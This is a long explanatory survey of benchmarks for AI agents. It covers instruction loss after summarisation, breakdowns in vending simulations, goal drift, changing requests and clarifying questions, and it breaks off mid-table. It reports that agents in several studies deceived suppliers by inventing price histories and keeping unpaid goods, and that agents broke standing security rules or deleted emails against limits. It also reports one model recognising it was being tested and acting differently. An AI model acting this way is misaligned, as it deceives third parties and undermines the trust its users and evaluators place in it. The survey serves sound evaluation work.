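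They also examined 269 instructions from real sessions in SWE-chat, the collection of programmers' logs. The next summary omitted 19% of them, or 24.5% according to a second judge. It omitted only 6.2% of instructions about which features to build, but 35.9% of those about how to work and 36.8% of those about what to leave alone. The analyst's two limits are instructions about what to leave alone. An agent can often recover the purpose of its work by rereading its files, but a ban may appear only in the conversation.

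Summaries can also change an instruction. In an example from *Prune the Summary, Not the History* (2026), a user wanted to send a friend the movie titles the friend had asked for. The summary reduced this to sending "the comma-separated movie list", and the agent sent every title in the user's note. A tester therefore has to check that the summary preserves the instruction's meaning, not just that it mentions the instruction.

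Wang and colleagues' remedy is to have a small model gather such instructions from the user's messages into a separate list, which is attached to every summary. This method kept over 90% of the instructions, and agents then chose the compliant option in 93% to 96% of test questions. In the inbox test, restating the instruction after compaction reduced the number of sessions with deletions from 30 to 13. An agent can still ignore a limit that is in its context, so the tester has to measure both whether the limit stays in context and whether the agent follows it.

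### Steady decline or sudden breakdown

A graph of average scores can make agents appear to get slightly worse with every step when each one actually works well until it suddenly fails. Suppose an agent has a 0.5% chance at each step of losing track of the task for good. The share of runs still on track after n steps is

(1 − 0.005)^n

which is 61% after 100 steps and 37% after 200. The average falls smoothly, although no single run does. The distinction matters to the analyst, because regular spot checks would reveal a steady decline early, whereas a sudden breakdown could come just after a perfect check.

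*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) provides some of the clearest examples of sudden breakdowns. Agents started with $500 and ran a simulated vending machine with a $2 daily fee, and each model had five runs. Claude 3.5 Sonnet finished with $2,218 on average, counting unsold stock, but in its worst run it sold nothing and finished with $476. In its shortest run, it assumed that a delivery had arrived when it hadn't, failed to stock the machine, and declared the business closed. When the daily fee continued, it tried to report the charge to the FBI as a crime. Other agents made the same mistake about deliveries and rarely recovered, although waiting a few hours would have solved the problem.

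Backlund and Petersson argue that a full memory does not explain these breakdowns. Across nine models, the day the agent's memory filled up and the day its sales stopped had a correlation of only 0.167. But this figure depends heavily on one model, Gemini 2.0 Pro, whose sales stopped 86 days before its memory was full. Without it, the correlation is about 0.81. Even the higher correlation doesn't show that full memory caused the failures, since an agent that gets through more days per message will tend to reach both points later. Claude's results are better evidence for Backlund and Petersson's view, because its sales continued for 51 days, on average, after its memory was full.

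*Coherence Collapse* (2026), a study of failed coding runs, found that agents had lost coherence in 21.7% of the shortest quarter of runs and 63.7% of the longest quarter. Length may cause some of this difference, but confused agents also take longer because they keep trying things, so it is hard to separate length from failure. Among agents that had nearly correct code and then spoiled it, the damage came later in longer runs but was no more likely.

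Total breakdowns seem to have become rarer. Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* simulates a full year and, according to Epoch AI's guide of the same name, adds dishonest suppliers, failed deliveries and demands for refunds. GPT-6 Astra averaged $15,515 over five runs, with a reported spread of $1,074. If one of those runs had stalled near $500, the spread would have been about three times as large or more. Andon Labs thinks a good human strategy could earn about $63,000, so a run can avoid collapse and still include many poor decisions.

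### From simulations to ordinary work

Results from the trading simulation do not reliably predict how the same model behaves in other tests. In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents a standing rule and twelve requests, and placed comments opposing the rule in the code. GPT-5 mini, which kept its goal under pressure in the trading simulation, increasingly broke a rule that favoured speed over an extra security check, and by the ninth request it broke the rule every time. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok Code Fast 1 rarely broke that rule. When the rule favoured security and the comments favoured speed, GPT-5 mini mostly obeyed. How well an agent keeps a goal therefore depends on the goal, and a trading simulation with one pair of goals provides little evidence about that.

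The coding test is closer to ordinary work, but it has the same difficulty as the emergency room scenario. Some comments purportedly came from security reviewers or lawyers, and many users would want an agent to stop and ask about such a warning. A test of intent should record an agent's questions separately from its violations.

An agent can also keep its goal while acting against the user's intent. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that all three models pursued profit by deceiving suppliers. Claude Opus 5.5 invented price histories, and GPT-6 Sol kept goods it had not paid for. A score based on profit would reward this behavior, although few shop owners would want it done on their behalf.

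Agents may also behave differently because they recognise the test. 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology outlet, relays Andon Labs' account that Claude Fable 5.2 recalled the *Vending-Bench* paper during its run. It suspected that a supplier's bankruptcy was a trap and that customers' complaints were test questions. It placed only small orders and finished twelfth. Its result partly measures how it behaves when it thinks someone is testing it.

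Arike and colleagues advise against using their simulation to compare future models, and the models in both trading studies are out of date, so the design is more useful than the scores. For the sales report, a tester could put an old memo in the company's files saying that every board report should end with a recommendation, and make the database slow enough that a temporary table would help. The agent would first have to reconcile the two databases, and the harness would summarise the history at step 100. Code would check every step for writes, a judge would check every draft for recommendations, and someone would check whether the summary still included both limits. Ten runs with these pressures and ten without them would give a first comparison, and another ten could start from the record of an agent that had already written to the database.

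## Testing whether an agent follows a request that changes during the run

Suppose an analyst asks an agent, halfway through a run, to drop the North region from her report. A goal-drift test holds the agent to its original goal throughout the run, so it would lower the agent's score for obeying her. A test of changed requests needs a standard that changes with her request. It should also distinguish errors caused by following the old request, such as a total that still includes North, from other mistakes.

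### A request as a set that the user edits

Zhang and colleagues, who built the IntentFlux benchmark, treat the request at time t as a set of separate requirements, G_t. The user can edit the set in three ways:

Add(g): G_{t+1} = G_t ∪ {g}

Delete(g): G_{t+1} = G_t ∖ {g}

Replace(g, g′): G_{t+1} = (G_t ∖ {g}) ∪ {g′}

Here ∪ adds a requirement to the set and ∖ removes one. The tester applies the edits in order and grades the agent's result against the final set, G*.

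Suppose the analyst's company has four regions, and her request lists "cover North", "cover South", "cover East" and "cover West" as separate requirements. A later message to drop North then deletes a requirement. If the request instead says "cover all four regions", the same message replaces that requirement with "cover South, East and West". The correct report is the same either way, but a tester who wants to compare deletions with replacements has to decide how to word the original request first.

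When a requirement changes, the agent has to update both the set of requirements and the conclusions it drew from the old one. Suppose that at step 80 it put company sales at $40 million, including $6 million from North and $10 million from South. If the user then drops North, the total should become $34 million, and South's share should rise from 25% to 29%. Deleting "cover North" from the requirements leaves the old total and share in the agent's notes. The agent has to find the conclusions that relied on North and recompute or discard them, while keeping South's $10 million, the choice of database and the method for subtracting returns. Starting again would also remove the old total, but it would discard work that is still valid.

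### Changing requests with a known right answer

IntentFlux, from September 2026, starts with tasks that already have a grader, such as programming problems, school maths, database queries, summaries and calls to software tools. Zhang and colleagues turn each task into a dialogue whose final request is the original task. Before that, the simulated user replaces some requests, such as one programming language with another, and adds some requirements that it later withdraws.

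The researchers keep a withdrawn requirement in the test only if obeying it would change the grade. In the sales report, North qualifies because it has sales, so including it changes the total.

Harder dialogues allow the simulated user to replace more values and withdraw more requirements. In a preliminary study of 627 tasks, easy dialogues averaged 13 turns and hard ones averaged 37. In each hard dialogue, the user replaced about two values and withdrew two or three requirements. At the end, the user asks for the answer without repeating the request.

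The main measure compares each model with itself on the same 125 tasks:

gap = share fully correct when given the final request at once − share fully correct when the request changes

| Model | Final request at once | Easy changes | Medium changes | Hard changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.592 | 0.344 | 0.240 | 0.184 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.584 | 0.368 | 0.376 | 0.200 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.632 | 0.384 | 0.320 | 0.264 |
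| GLM 5.2 | 0.576 | 0.368 | 0.304 | 0.232 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.608 | 0.376 | 0.264 | 0.224 |
| HY3 | 0.592 | 0.328 | 0.304 | 0.200 |
| Qwen3.6 Plus | 0.640 | 0.448 | 0.312 | 0.192 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 0.592 | 0.288 | 0.240 | 0.232 |

For Claude Opus 4.7, the gap in the hard condition is 0.592 − 0.184 = 0.408, with a 95% interval from 0.304 to 0.512. This understates the drop, because full credit is nearly impossible on 42 of the 125 tasks, where the grader gives partial credit for written text. Gemini 3.5 Flash, the only model with a breakdown by task, never got full credit on those tasks. If the same was true of Opus 4.7, it solved 74 of the other 83 tasks when it had the final request from the start, and only 23 when the request changed.

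### Longer conversations and scattered requests

Hard dialogues are also long, so Zhang and colleagues ran a control for length on Qwen3.5-122B. The control has the same number of turns, but the user gives the final request in the first message and afterwards only confirms that nothing has changed. Qwen's mean score was 0.778 with a single message, 0.734 in the long control and 0.469 when the request changed. These scores are for a different model and include partial credit, so they can't be compared with the figures for Opus 4.7.

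Length therefore explains little of the loss overall. In most kinds of task other than maths, the model scored almost the same in the control as with a single message. In maths, length explains all of the loss, since the model scored 0.952 with a single message and 0.667 in both long conditions. The researchers attribute this drop to the model committing to an answer too early.

Some of the fall from 0.734 to 0.469 may come from having to piece the request together from many messages, which would be hard even if the user never withdrew anything. The control doesn't rule this out because it puts the whole request in the first message. An earlier study, *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, found that leading models did significantly worse in multi-turn conversations than with a full specification in one message. To separate this effect from that of changing requirements, a tester needs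 a further control in which the requirements arrive one at a time and none is later changed or withdrawn.

A change can cause a failure even when the agent is no longer following the old requirement. Zhang and colleagues examined failed runs and found that agents often did leave out what the user had deleted. When the user replaced a value in a call to a software tool, a common mistake was to put the new value in the wrong place. The analyst's agent would make this mistake if she asked for euros in the summary table and it converted the chart instead.

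### Keeping a list of what still stands

The researchers also tested two systems that shorten the agent's history, which could help by dropping old requirements. Neither changed the mean score much. Qwen3.5-122B scored 0.367 on the medium dialogues without help, 0.354 with a rolling summary and 0.392 with a system that compacts the history in two phases. A summary can accurately record that the user wanted North and later didn't, but still leave the agent to work out how that affects the total.

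Their own repair, StateForge, has a second model update a list of active requirements after every user message. When the user withdraws a requirement, this tracker removes it along with any conclusions that depended on it. The agent sees the list just before the latest message, and a final check makes it try again if the answer breaks the required format. The mean score rose from 0.367 to 0.467. When the researchers supplied the true final request instead of the tracker's estimate, it reached 0.549. (Qwen's 0.469 in the comparison with the long control comes from a separate experiment, so its closeness to 0.467 means nothing.)

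It isn't clear that the list of current requirements itself caused the improvement. In a rerun that allowed the same number of model calls and the same amount of text, StateForge scored 0.428 and a neutral recap of the conversation scored 0.441, a difference well within chance. The quality of the tracker does matter, though. With a small 2-billion-parameter model as the tracker, the score was 0.156, much lower than the agent's score without a tracker in the first experiment, so a wrong list may well be worse than no list.

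More than half of the loss remained even when the agent was given the true final request (0.549, still far below 0.778). The old conversation was still in its context. An analyst who has changed her mind several times may do better to write out the current request and give it to a new agent, at least if the work so far is easy to repeat.

A test can also miss an agent's difficulty with changing requests if the simulated user restates the final request. Zhang and colleagues ran Qwen3.5-122B on 100 interactive tasks such as arranging deliveries and travel. It scored 0.697 when given the final request at once and 0.594 when the request changed during the run. When the request changed but the simulated user summed up the final version at the end, it scored 0.720. The share of fully correct results was 19% in all three conditions, so only partial credit differed. Testers should still check what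 their simulated user says in its closing messages.

### Interrupting a web task

Most IntentFlux tasks end in an answer, so there is little for the agent to undo. In *When Users Change Their Mind* (April 2026), Zou, Miao and colleagues interrupt agents while they are clicking through websites. Their benchmark, InterruptBench, uses 165 tasks on copies of sites such as a shop, a forum and a map. For each task, Claude Opus 4.5 wrote an altered opening request and a later message that restores the original request. The message adds a missing detail, revises a wrong one or retracts an extra condition.

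To time the interruption, the researchers first let the agent finish the altered request and count its actions. They then replay the run up to 60% of that length and insert the user's message. If the first run took 20 actions, the message arrives after action 12. They count success by the number of actions the agent needs after the change:

SR(k) = number of tasks completed within k actions of the change / number of tasks

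Most of the recovery happened early. When the message added details, Claude Opus 4.5 had completed about 50% of tasks ten actions later and 55% after thirty. An agent that hadn't recovered within ten actions usually didn't recover at all. These tasks are fairly short, though, and an agent writing a report over 200 steps might need much longer to recover.

For comparison, Zou and colleagues also graded runs that never received the message against the user's final request. These are the final success rates, worked out from their counts:

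| Change | Claude Opus 4.5 without the message | Claude Opus 4.5 with it | DeepSeek-V3.1 without the message | DeepSeek-V3.1 with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 13% | 55% | 12% | 30% |
| Revision | 2% | 54% | 2% | 26% |
| Retraction | 30% | 52% | 16% | 30% |

The retractions look doubtful as tests. The researchers wanted any run that missed a message to reach a different answer, but Opus met the final request in 30% of tasks without ever learning that the user had dropped a condition. Either the condition made no difference to the answer, or the agent had ignored it from the start. The researchers reviewed the messages by hand, but running the grader on a result that obeys the withdrawn condition, as IntentFlux does, would have caught any condition that made no difference.

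The comparison also can't show how much changing the request lowers performance. An agent might fail 45% of these tasks because it handles interruptions badly, or because the tasks are hard. Running the same tasks with the final request given at the start would distinguish these explanations. In the experiment with several interruptions, Opus's score rose from 21% after one message to 42% after three. Each message supplied information that the agent needed, so the rise doesn't mean that agents benefit from users who keep changing their minds.

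In one example, a user wants to compare walking and driving times to Carnegie Mellon University but doesn't name a starting point. The agent enters downtown Pittsburgh and requests directions. The user then says that the trip starts from Randyland, a museum. In the failed run, the agent leaves the old starting point on the page and reports times for the wrong route. Even when a user only adds information and withdraws nothing, the agent can be left with outdated conclusions if it has already guessed the missing detail. A tester can check for this by looking at the page as well as the answer, and in the sales report by looking at the query behind the total.

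### Corrections and switches of task

Tack, Laban and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent*, published in July, separate three things that IntentFlux mixes together. The user can reveal a detail late, correct a detail, or switch to a related task that keeps some of the same details. Like IntentFlux, their method works backwards from a task with a known answer, so the original grader still applies. They also test each kind of change alone. These are GPT-5.5's scores, in percent, with each kind of change occurring twice:

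| | Maths | Database queries | Web research | Coding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole request at once | 99.0 | 80.0 | 65.0 | 86.0 |
| Details revealed late | 96.0 | 76.0 | 46.0 | 80.0 |
| Details corrected | 97.0 | 77.0 | 61.0 | 90.0 |
| Task switched | 87.5 | 65.0 | 62.0 | 82.0 |
| All three | 80.5 | 71.0 | 57.0 | 80.0 |

Corrections alone did little harm. Scores changed by two to four points, on samples of 50 to 200 tasks, and the coding score went up. Two clear corrections, introduced with phrases like "Wait, I need to correct that", are much easier to follow than a hard IntentFlux dialogue with several obsolete items spread over 37 turns. The analyst's single message about North is closer to the clear corrections, if the agent hasn't yet built much on the old total.

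In web research, details that arrived late and never changed did the most harm, which supports the suspicion that scattered requirements explain part of the loss in IntentFlux. In maths and database queries, switching tasks did the most harm. One simulated user first asks for a list of bank customers, then for the count instead, still meaning only women born before 1950 in the district of Sokolov. An agent can fail here by producing the list (stale intent) or by counting all the customers (dropping requirements that still stand). The analyst would make the same kind of switch if she asked for a short email to the board instead of a report. The agent should then keep the fiscal quarter and the currency but drop the page for each region.

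Tack and colleagues tested whether agents lose track of the request or know it but fail to act on it. After each message in the maths dialogues, they asked GPT-5.1 what the user currently wanted. It answered correctly 96% of the time with two corrections and 82% with two switches. In a separate test with database queries, they reminded GPT-5.5 of the full current request at every turn. Its score after task switches rose from 65% to 75%, still below the 80% it reached with a single message. The models therefore had some trouble both tracking the request and acting on it, as in the IntentFlux experiment that supplied the true request.

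Their control for length also gave results that agree with IntentFlux's. Adding three messages that repeated earlier ones left GPT-5.1's maths score at about 87%, but using those turns for further changes lowered it to 82%. The difference is 11 problems out of 200, so some of it could be due to chance.

In the paper's tests, GPT-5.1, Grok 4.20 and Mistral Large 3 solved none of the 50 coding tasks when all three kinds of change were made. The researchers link such drops in score to a limit of 100 tool calls per user message, which several agents used up, mostly by searching through files. They had raised the limit to 200 for two models that hit it more readily, and one of these, DeepSeek V3.2, scored 76% with or without the changes. The zeros are probably due more to the limit than to trouble following a changed request, so they should be set aside, and testers should report runs that reach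 the limit separately.

### Changes the user doesn't announce

In all three of these benchmarks the user announces each change. A separate team, Zhang and colleagues, built Drift-Bench++ (September 2026) around users who often don't, so the agent usually finds out by asking or by having a proposal rejected. The user also has limited patience, which falls with each question or rejected proposal:

b_{t+1} = b_t − c(a_t)

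where b_t is the patience left and c(a_t) is the cost of the agent's action. In the shopping tasks a question costs 2 and a rejected purchase costs 4. With 6 units left, one question followed by one rejected purchase brings the user's patience to zero, and the user stops shopping. Once it can't afford a question, it has to act on what it knows.

The researchers ran the same tasks with and without these changes. In customer-service tasks for an online retailer, the changes lowered the success rate of a DeepSeek-V4-Pro agent that could not ask questions from 73.4% to 49.9%. A version that could ask questions fell from 86.9% to 67.6%. The same two agents lost less in shopping and airline tasks, between about 7 and 10 percentage points.

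Drift-Bench++ also measures staleness, which counts failures whose result fits an earlier version of the user's intent. Staleness was 66% for the retail agent that couldn't ask and 72% for the one that could, but below 10% for both in the shopping tasks. Changes lowered success in both settings, but stale intent was a common reason for failure only in retail. Grading each failed result a second time, against the request as it stood before the change, would reveal this difference, which the fall in success alone doesn't show. If the analyst's agent reports $40 million, that figure matches the old request, while a total of $31 million matches neither version and suggests some other mistake.

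### How far simulated changes resemble real ones

People do change their requests, but there is little evidence of how often. In Anthropic's records, changed requirements account for 5% of interruptions in its coding agent. Drift-Bench++ examined 16,596 sessions collected over ten weeks from an unnamed agent product in real use. Among sessions on which two LLM judges fully agreed, 23.7% showed a mismatch between what the user had said and what the user wanted. These sessions took more tool calls and received lower quality scores. They included every kind of change in the benchmark, but the 23.7% also counts users who expressed a fixed request badly, so it doesn't measure how often people change their minds. The data are private, so nobody else can check the labels.

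In an audit of 100 messages from IntentFlux's user simulator, 96% faithfully carried out the scheduled edit. This shows that the simulator follows its script, but not that real people talk that way. In the Drift-Bench++ retail tasks, the agent that could ask questions succeeded 77% of the time with a simulated user who relies on others for guidance, but 41% of the time on the same tasks with one who avoids committing to answers. That difference is larger than the effect of removing the changes to the request. How well the agent would do with real users therefore depends heavily on which type is more typical, and Drift-Bench++ makes no claim about that.

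The changes in these tests are also tidier than real ones. Conversations in IntentFlux, InterruptBench and the tests by Tack and colleagues all have an invented beginning and end on a well-specified task from an existing benchmark. Real users often go the other way, from a clear request to a half-formed idea prompted by something in the draft. Tack and colleagues acknowledge that their users sound alike and make only one change per message, whereas real users may correct one thing while switching to another. IntentFlux also discards withdrawn requirements that wouldn't affect the grade. This makes the test sensitive, but it means 0.184 doesn't estimate how often Opus 4.7 would succeed with ordinary users who change their minds.

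A company could make its tests more realistic by using its own session logs. A tester would look for messages in which a user withdrew or replaced a request, replay each run up to that point, and let a newer agent continue from the user's actual message. The grading checklist would include whatever the message changed. Some messages would refer to a draft the old agent had written, so the new agent would need that draft, including any mistakes in it.

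## Testing whether an agent asks when the request is incomplete

The analyst's opening request left out five details, such as which calendar and which database to use. An agent can look some of these up and ask her about the rest. To test whether it does, a tester takes a task the agent can already do, removes a detail from the request, confirms that the missing detail matters, and gives the agent a way to ask. The tester then counts the tasks the agent completes and the questions it asks the user.

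### Removing information from a request

*LHAW* (Pu, Lee and colleagues, February 2026) applies this procedure to three existing benchmarks. TheAgentCompany simulates office work at a software company, SWE-Bench Pro consists of repairs to real software projects, and MCP-Atlas tests agents on a wide range of tools. The researchers kept tasks on which current models did reasonably well when given the complete request. If an agent can't write the report even with every detail, its failure with fewer details is no evidence that it should have asked.

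A language model then splits each request into pieces and sorts them into four kinds:

| Kind | What the agent doesn't know without it | Example from the sales report |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | What to produce, or what counts as finished | How much detail to include |
| Constraint | The rules, limits or method to apply | Whether to subtract returns |
| Input | Which file, source or system to use | Which of the two databases to query |
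| Context | Background knowledge and conventions | That "quarter" means fiscal quarter |

The model also rates each piece for how badly the task would suffer without it and how easily an agent could guess it, using only the values 0, 0.5 and 1. It ranks the pieces by

priority = criticality × (1 − guessability)

The fiscal calendar would score 1 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.5, because a wrong guess ruins the report but old board reports might contain the answer. These ratings are only predictions, so the researchers ran agents on the shortened requests and sorted them by the results. A gap is outcome-critical if every attempt fails, divergent if some attempts succeed and the results vary, and benign if every attempt succeeds. They discarded requests that had become a different but complete task, such as "find all users aged 18 to 34" shortened to "find all users". The final set has 285 incomplete requests,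 of which 121 are outcome-critical, 94 divergent and 70 benign.

The classes depend on the agents used for the trials, and three attempts is a small sample. An agent with a 30% chance of success fails three times in a row about a third of the time, so some gaps will be classed as outcome-critical by chance. Claude Opus 4.5 later solved 14% of the outcome-critical MCP-Atlas tasks without asking any questions.

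The 285 requests omit a needed piece of information, but people often leave a vague phrase in its place. In a separate trial on TheAgentCompany, Gemini 3 Flash solved 29.6% of tasks when the researchers deleted information and 19.2% when they replaced it with phrases such as "the file". They suggest that vague references cause agents to make confident wrong assumptions, whereas an obvious gap may alert them. An analyst with two databases would naturally write "the database", so both versions are worth testing.

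### Success and gain per question

Pu and colleagues count a task as solved if at least one of three attempts succeeds, a measure called pass@3. On MCP-Atlas, Claude Opus 4.5 solved every task when the request was complete, 47% when it was incomplete, and 78% when it was incomplete but the agent could ask a simulated user questions. Most of the improvement from asking came on tasks with outcome-critical gaps, where the score rose from 14% to 70%. Pass@3 is lenient here because an agent that asks the necessary question in only one of three attempts can still get full credit, while the analyst would normally get one attempt.

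To compare benefit with effort, the researchers divide the improvement by the number of questions:

gain per question = percentage points gained / questions asked

Claude Sonnet 4.5 gained 32 points on MCP-Atlas with 186 questions, or 0.17 points per question. GPT-5.2 also gained 32 points there, but it asked in 97% of trials and gained 0.07 points per question. Gemini 3 Pro asked in 18% of trials on TheAgentCompany and gained 0.24 points per question, the highest in the study.

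Those two results come from different benchmarks. On TheAgentCompany, GPT-5.2 asked in 87% of trials and gained 6.5 points, while Gemini gained more per question but only 4.8 points overall, or about four of the 85 tasks. The published figures are also hard to reconcile. If Gemini asked in 18% of 255 trials, averaging 1.06 questions in each of those trials, it asked about 49 questions and gained 0.10 points per question, not the published 0.24. The same calculation gives GPT-5.2 about 0.02, so Gemini still gained more per question, but I wouldn't rely on the size of the difference.

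Gain per question also depends on the size of the test. Doubling the number of tasks doubles the number of questions but leaves the percentage gain unchanged, so gain per question halves even though the agent behaves the same. Testers should instead divide the number of extra tasks solved by the number of questions. By that measure, Sonnet 4.5 asked about six questions for each extra task it solved, which is worthwhile if a wrong report takes more of the analyst's time than answering six questions.

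### A user who should not be disturbed

Agents change how often they ask questions when their instructions describe the user's time as scarce. Pu and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 three descriptions of the user on the MCP-Atlas tasks. In one, "busy executive," they told it to interrupt only if going ahead would lead to a factual failure, and to make reasonable assumptions about minor details. In another, "supervisor," they told it that the user was waiting to answer and that it should not guess. The scores below are the average share of each task's requirements that the agent met.

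| Description of the user | Questions | Score | Gain per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Busy executive | 124 | 56.0% | 0.13 |
| None | 186 | 62.6% | 0.13 |
| Available but working on other things | 241 | 63.1% | 0.10 |
| Supervisor | 266 | 64.9% | 0.09 |

The executive instruction cut the number of questions by a third and lowered the score by 6.6 points. Adding the supervisor description where there had been none led to 80 more questions but raised the score by only 2.3 points. The first questions an agent asks therefore seem to help much more than the later ones, which an average over all questions hides. The agent was also fairly selective, asking 0.99 questions per trial about outcome-critical gaps for the supervisor and 0.22 about benign gaps for the executive.

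Although these agents had no description of the user, their instructions said that the task "may be missing critical information" and told them to ask for it. Deployed agents without such instructions may ask less often, so a tester who wants to predict ordinary behaviour should use the product's own instructions.

### Gaps that appear during the work

In the *LHAW* tasks, the missing information was originally in the request, and a careful reader can sometimes see at once that it's gone. The analyst's agent, however, would learn that there are two databases only when it connected to them. *HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, April 2026) tests for gaps like this one, which an agent discovers only after starting work. Its 300 tasks, half database queries and half software repairs, contain 1,131 gaps that human experts planted, usually three to five per task.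 Of these, 42% are missing values, 36% are ambiguous requirements and 22% are contradictions. One query asks for the number of "quick pit stops" without defining "quick".

Most of these gaps emerge during the work. On database tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 found 61% of the gaps when it could explore the database, but only 11% when it could only read the request and ask questions.

The researchers accept a task only if models almost never solve it without asking, with a pass rate of at most 5%, and if at least one model comes close to 90% when it has all the answers. These are their main results, again as pass@3:

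| Model | Database tasks, full information | Database tasks, agent must ask | Software tasks, full information | Software tasks, agent must ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 69.1% | 9.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 84.7% | 5.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 67.3% | 1.3% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 67.3% | 2.0% |

Part of the fall occurs because each task needs several answers. Opus 4.6 closed 61.2% of the gaps in the database tasks, which have about four each. If gaps and attempts were independent, it would close all four in 0.612⁴ = 14% of attempts, and in at least one of three attempts for about 36% of tasks, close to the 39.3% it achieved. So an agent can miss a minority of the gaps and still fail most of the tasks. For example, it could fail the analyst's task by asking about everything except the quarter.

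### Precision, recall and Ask-F1

An agent could close nearly every gap by asking about everything. To penalise this, Trinh and colleagues combine two shares:

precision = relevant questions / all questions

recall = gaps closed / all gaps

Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A question is relevant if it targets one of the planted gaps. Suppose the agent asks the analyst six questions, four of them relevant, and closes four of the five gaps in her request. Its precision is 4/6 = 67%, its recall is 4/5 = 80%, and its Ask-F1 is 73%. If it asked 50 questions to close the same four gaps, and only four were relevant, precision would drop to 8% and Ask-F1 to 14.5%. A simple average of precision and recall would be 44%, which would overrate an agent that asks 50 questions about one report.

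Ask-F1 weights all gaps equally, so the agent scores 73% whether it missed the level of detail or the fiscal quarter. The tester should report separately whether the agent closed each gap that would ruin the result, as with vetoes on a checklist.

The measure also depends on how the benchmark counts questions. It matches each question to at most one gap, so an agent that asks about the currency and the database together gets credit for only one of them. This simplifies scoring, but a real analyst may prefer one message with two short questions to two interruptions. A sensible question about something the experts didn't plant, such as whether the board wants a chart, lowers the agent's precision.

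### Training an agent to ask

Trinh and colleagues also trained a model, Qwen3 32B, to ask better questions. The model received 0.3 points for each question about an open gap and lost 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated question. It also received a final reward equal to the share of gaps it had found. The researchers trained separate copies on 120 database tasks and 120 software tasks, and tested them on 30 new tasks of each kind. Precision, recall and the share of tasks solved all improved, even though the model wasn't rewarded for solving the task. The copy trained on database tasks also asked better questions in software tasks, and vice versa, so the model seems to have learned something that isn't specific to databases.

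The reward encodes a view of what the user's time is worth. Ignoring the final bonus, a question with probability p of hitting a gap is worth asking if

0.3p > 0.1(1 − p)

which holds whenever p is above 25%. In a task with four gaps, the bonus adds another 0.25 for each gap found and lowers the threshold to about 15%. An agent trained this way would learn to ask questions that are irrelevant more than four times out of five, if nothing better were available. For a busy analyst, a developer should make irrelevant questions more expensive.

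### Complete requests and unstated limits

Every task in that training contained gaps, so the model never had to recognise a complete request. A test also needs some complete requests, because otherwise an agent that always asks would look excellent on recall. *CLEAT* (2026) trains agents to ask for clarification and tests them on IN3, a set of both vague and complete instructions. The trained agent asked for clarification on 85.6% of the vague instructions and correctly decided whether to ask on 83.95% of all instructions. Other methods with similar asking rates differed considerably in how often they made the right decision.

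For the sales report, this means running the agent on both the complete and the incomplete request, each with and without the ability to ask questions. The runs with the complete request show how many needless questions the agent asks and whether being able to ask makes its work worse.

Agents are especially poor at asking about limits that nobody has mentioned. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, October 2026) tested five models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM-5.3, in four harnesses on 48 tasks with missing or ambiguous goals, context and constraints, for a total of 20,160 runs. For example, the incomplete versions of a sales report task omit which source is authoritative. When the request left out a restriction on what they could do, agents finished the work in 77.5% of runs, about as often as with the full request. But they respected the unstated restriction in only 4.7% of runs, and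 no run did both.

Because nobody answered the agents' questions in this study, Huang and colleagues estimated the benefit of asking by replacing the result of each run that asked with the same agent's average result on the complete request. Estimated success rose from 12.5% to 36.6% when the goal was missing. When a restriction was missing, it rose only from 0% to 3.2%, which suggests that about one of these runs in 24 had asked anything. The difference makes sense, because a missing restriction doesn't stop the work as a missing goal does. If the analyst hadn't said that the agent must not alter the database, the agent would probably never have asked. She should state such limits herself, and a tester shouldn't expect the agent's questions to make up for leaving them out.

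How often agents asked depended more on the harness than on the model. Agents in the NullClaw harness asked in 26.6% of the runs with incomplete requests, compared with 8.5% to 10.7% in the other three harnesses. Anyone publishing an asking rate should therefore always name the harness.

### Finding the answer without asking

Trinh and colleagues make their gaps impossible to guess by rejecting any whose answer appears in the agent's files or is a common default, such as retrying three times. This prevents a lucky guess from passing as good judgment, but it also means that asking is always the right response to a gap. In an office, the analyst's fiscal calendar might be in last quarter's report, and an agent that asks her about it wastes her time. An agent could therefore do very well on these tasks and still ask users questions it could have answered itself.

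*π-BENCH* (2026) covers the other half of the skill. It has five simulated users, among them a pharmacist and a law trainee, each with 20 tasks in a shared workspace. The first request in each task leaves out some of the user's wishes. The agent may satisfy a wish unprompted, using files or earlier sessions, or draw it out with a specific question. If it does neither, the user eventually tells it. The score for proactivity is

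proactivity = (wishes met unprompted + wishes drawn out by a question) / all hidden wishes

If the analyst's agent found the calendar and the currency in old reports, asked about returns, and had to be told about the database and the level of detail, it would score 3/5 = 60%.

The nine models tested met between 44% and 63% of the hidden wishes unprompted, but drew out only 8% to 12% by asking a question. Users had to supply the remaining 26% to 47%, so agents could evidently ask much more. Earlier sessions reduced their need to ask. When the researchers removed the related earlier sessions for three of the models, proactivity on the later tasks fell by 9.5 points on average, while the share of final requirements met fell by only 2.5 points. The work still got done because the simulated user eventually explained everything, but this took more effort from the user.

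When an agent satisfies a preference the user never stated, it may have just guessed correctly. For example, an agent that always reports in dollars will satisfy a user who wants dollars, even if it never checked. To test for guessing, a tester can prepare a second version of the company's files in which the fiscal year starts in April instead of February. If the agent's second quarter moves to July through September, it read the calendar, but if the quarter stays the same, it was guessing.

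### Requests that are wrong

Sometimes the request contains a mistake. The analyst might name a database table that no longer exists, or write "gross" when she means "net". *Drift-Bench* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, February 2026), published several months before Drift-Bench++, plants four kinds of fault in requests that models could otherwise handle. The table gives DeepSeek-V3.2's success rates on operating-system and database tasks. With the original requests, it scored 84.8%.

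| Fault | What is wrong with the request | Without asking | With asking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intention | It hides or misstates the user's goal | 49.0% | 55.3% |
| Premise | It rests on a false assumption | 57.2% | 67.3% |
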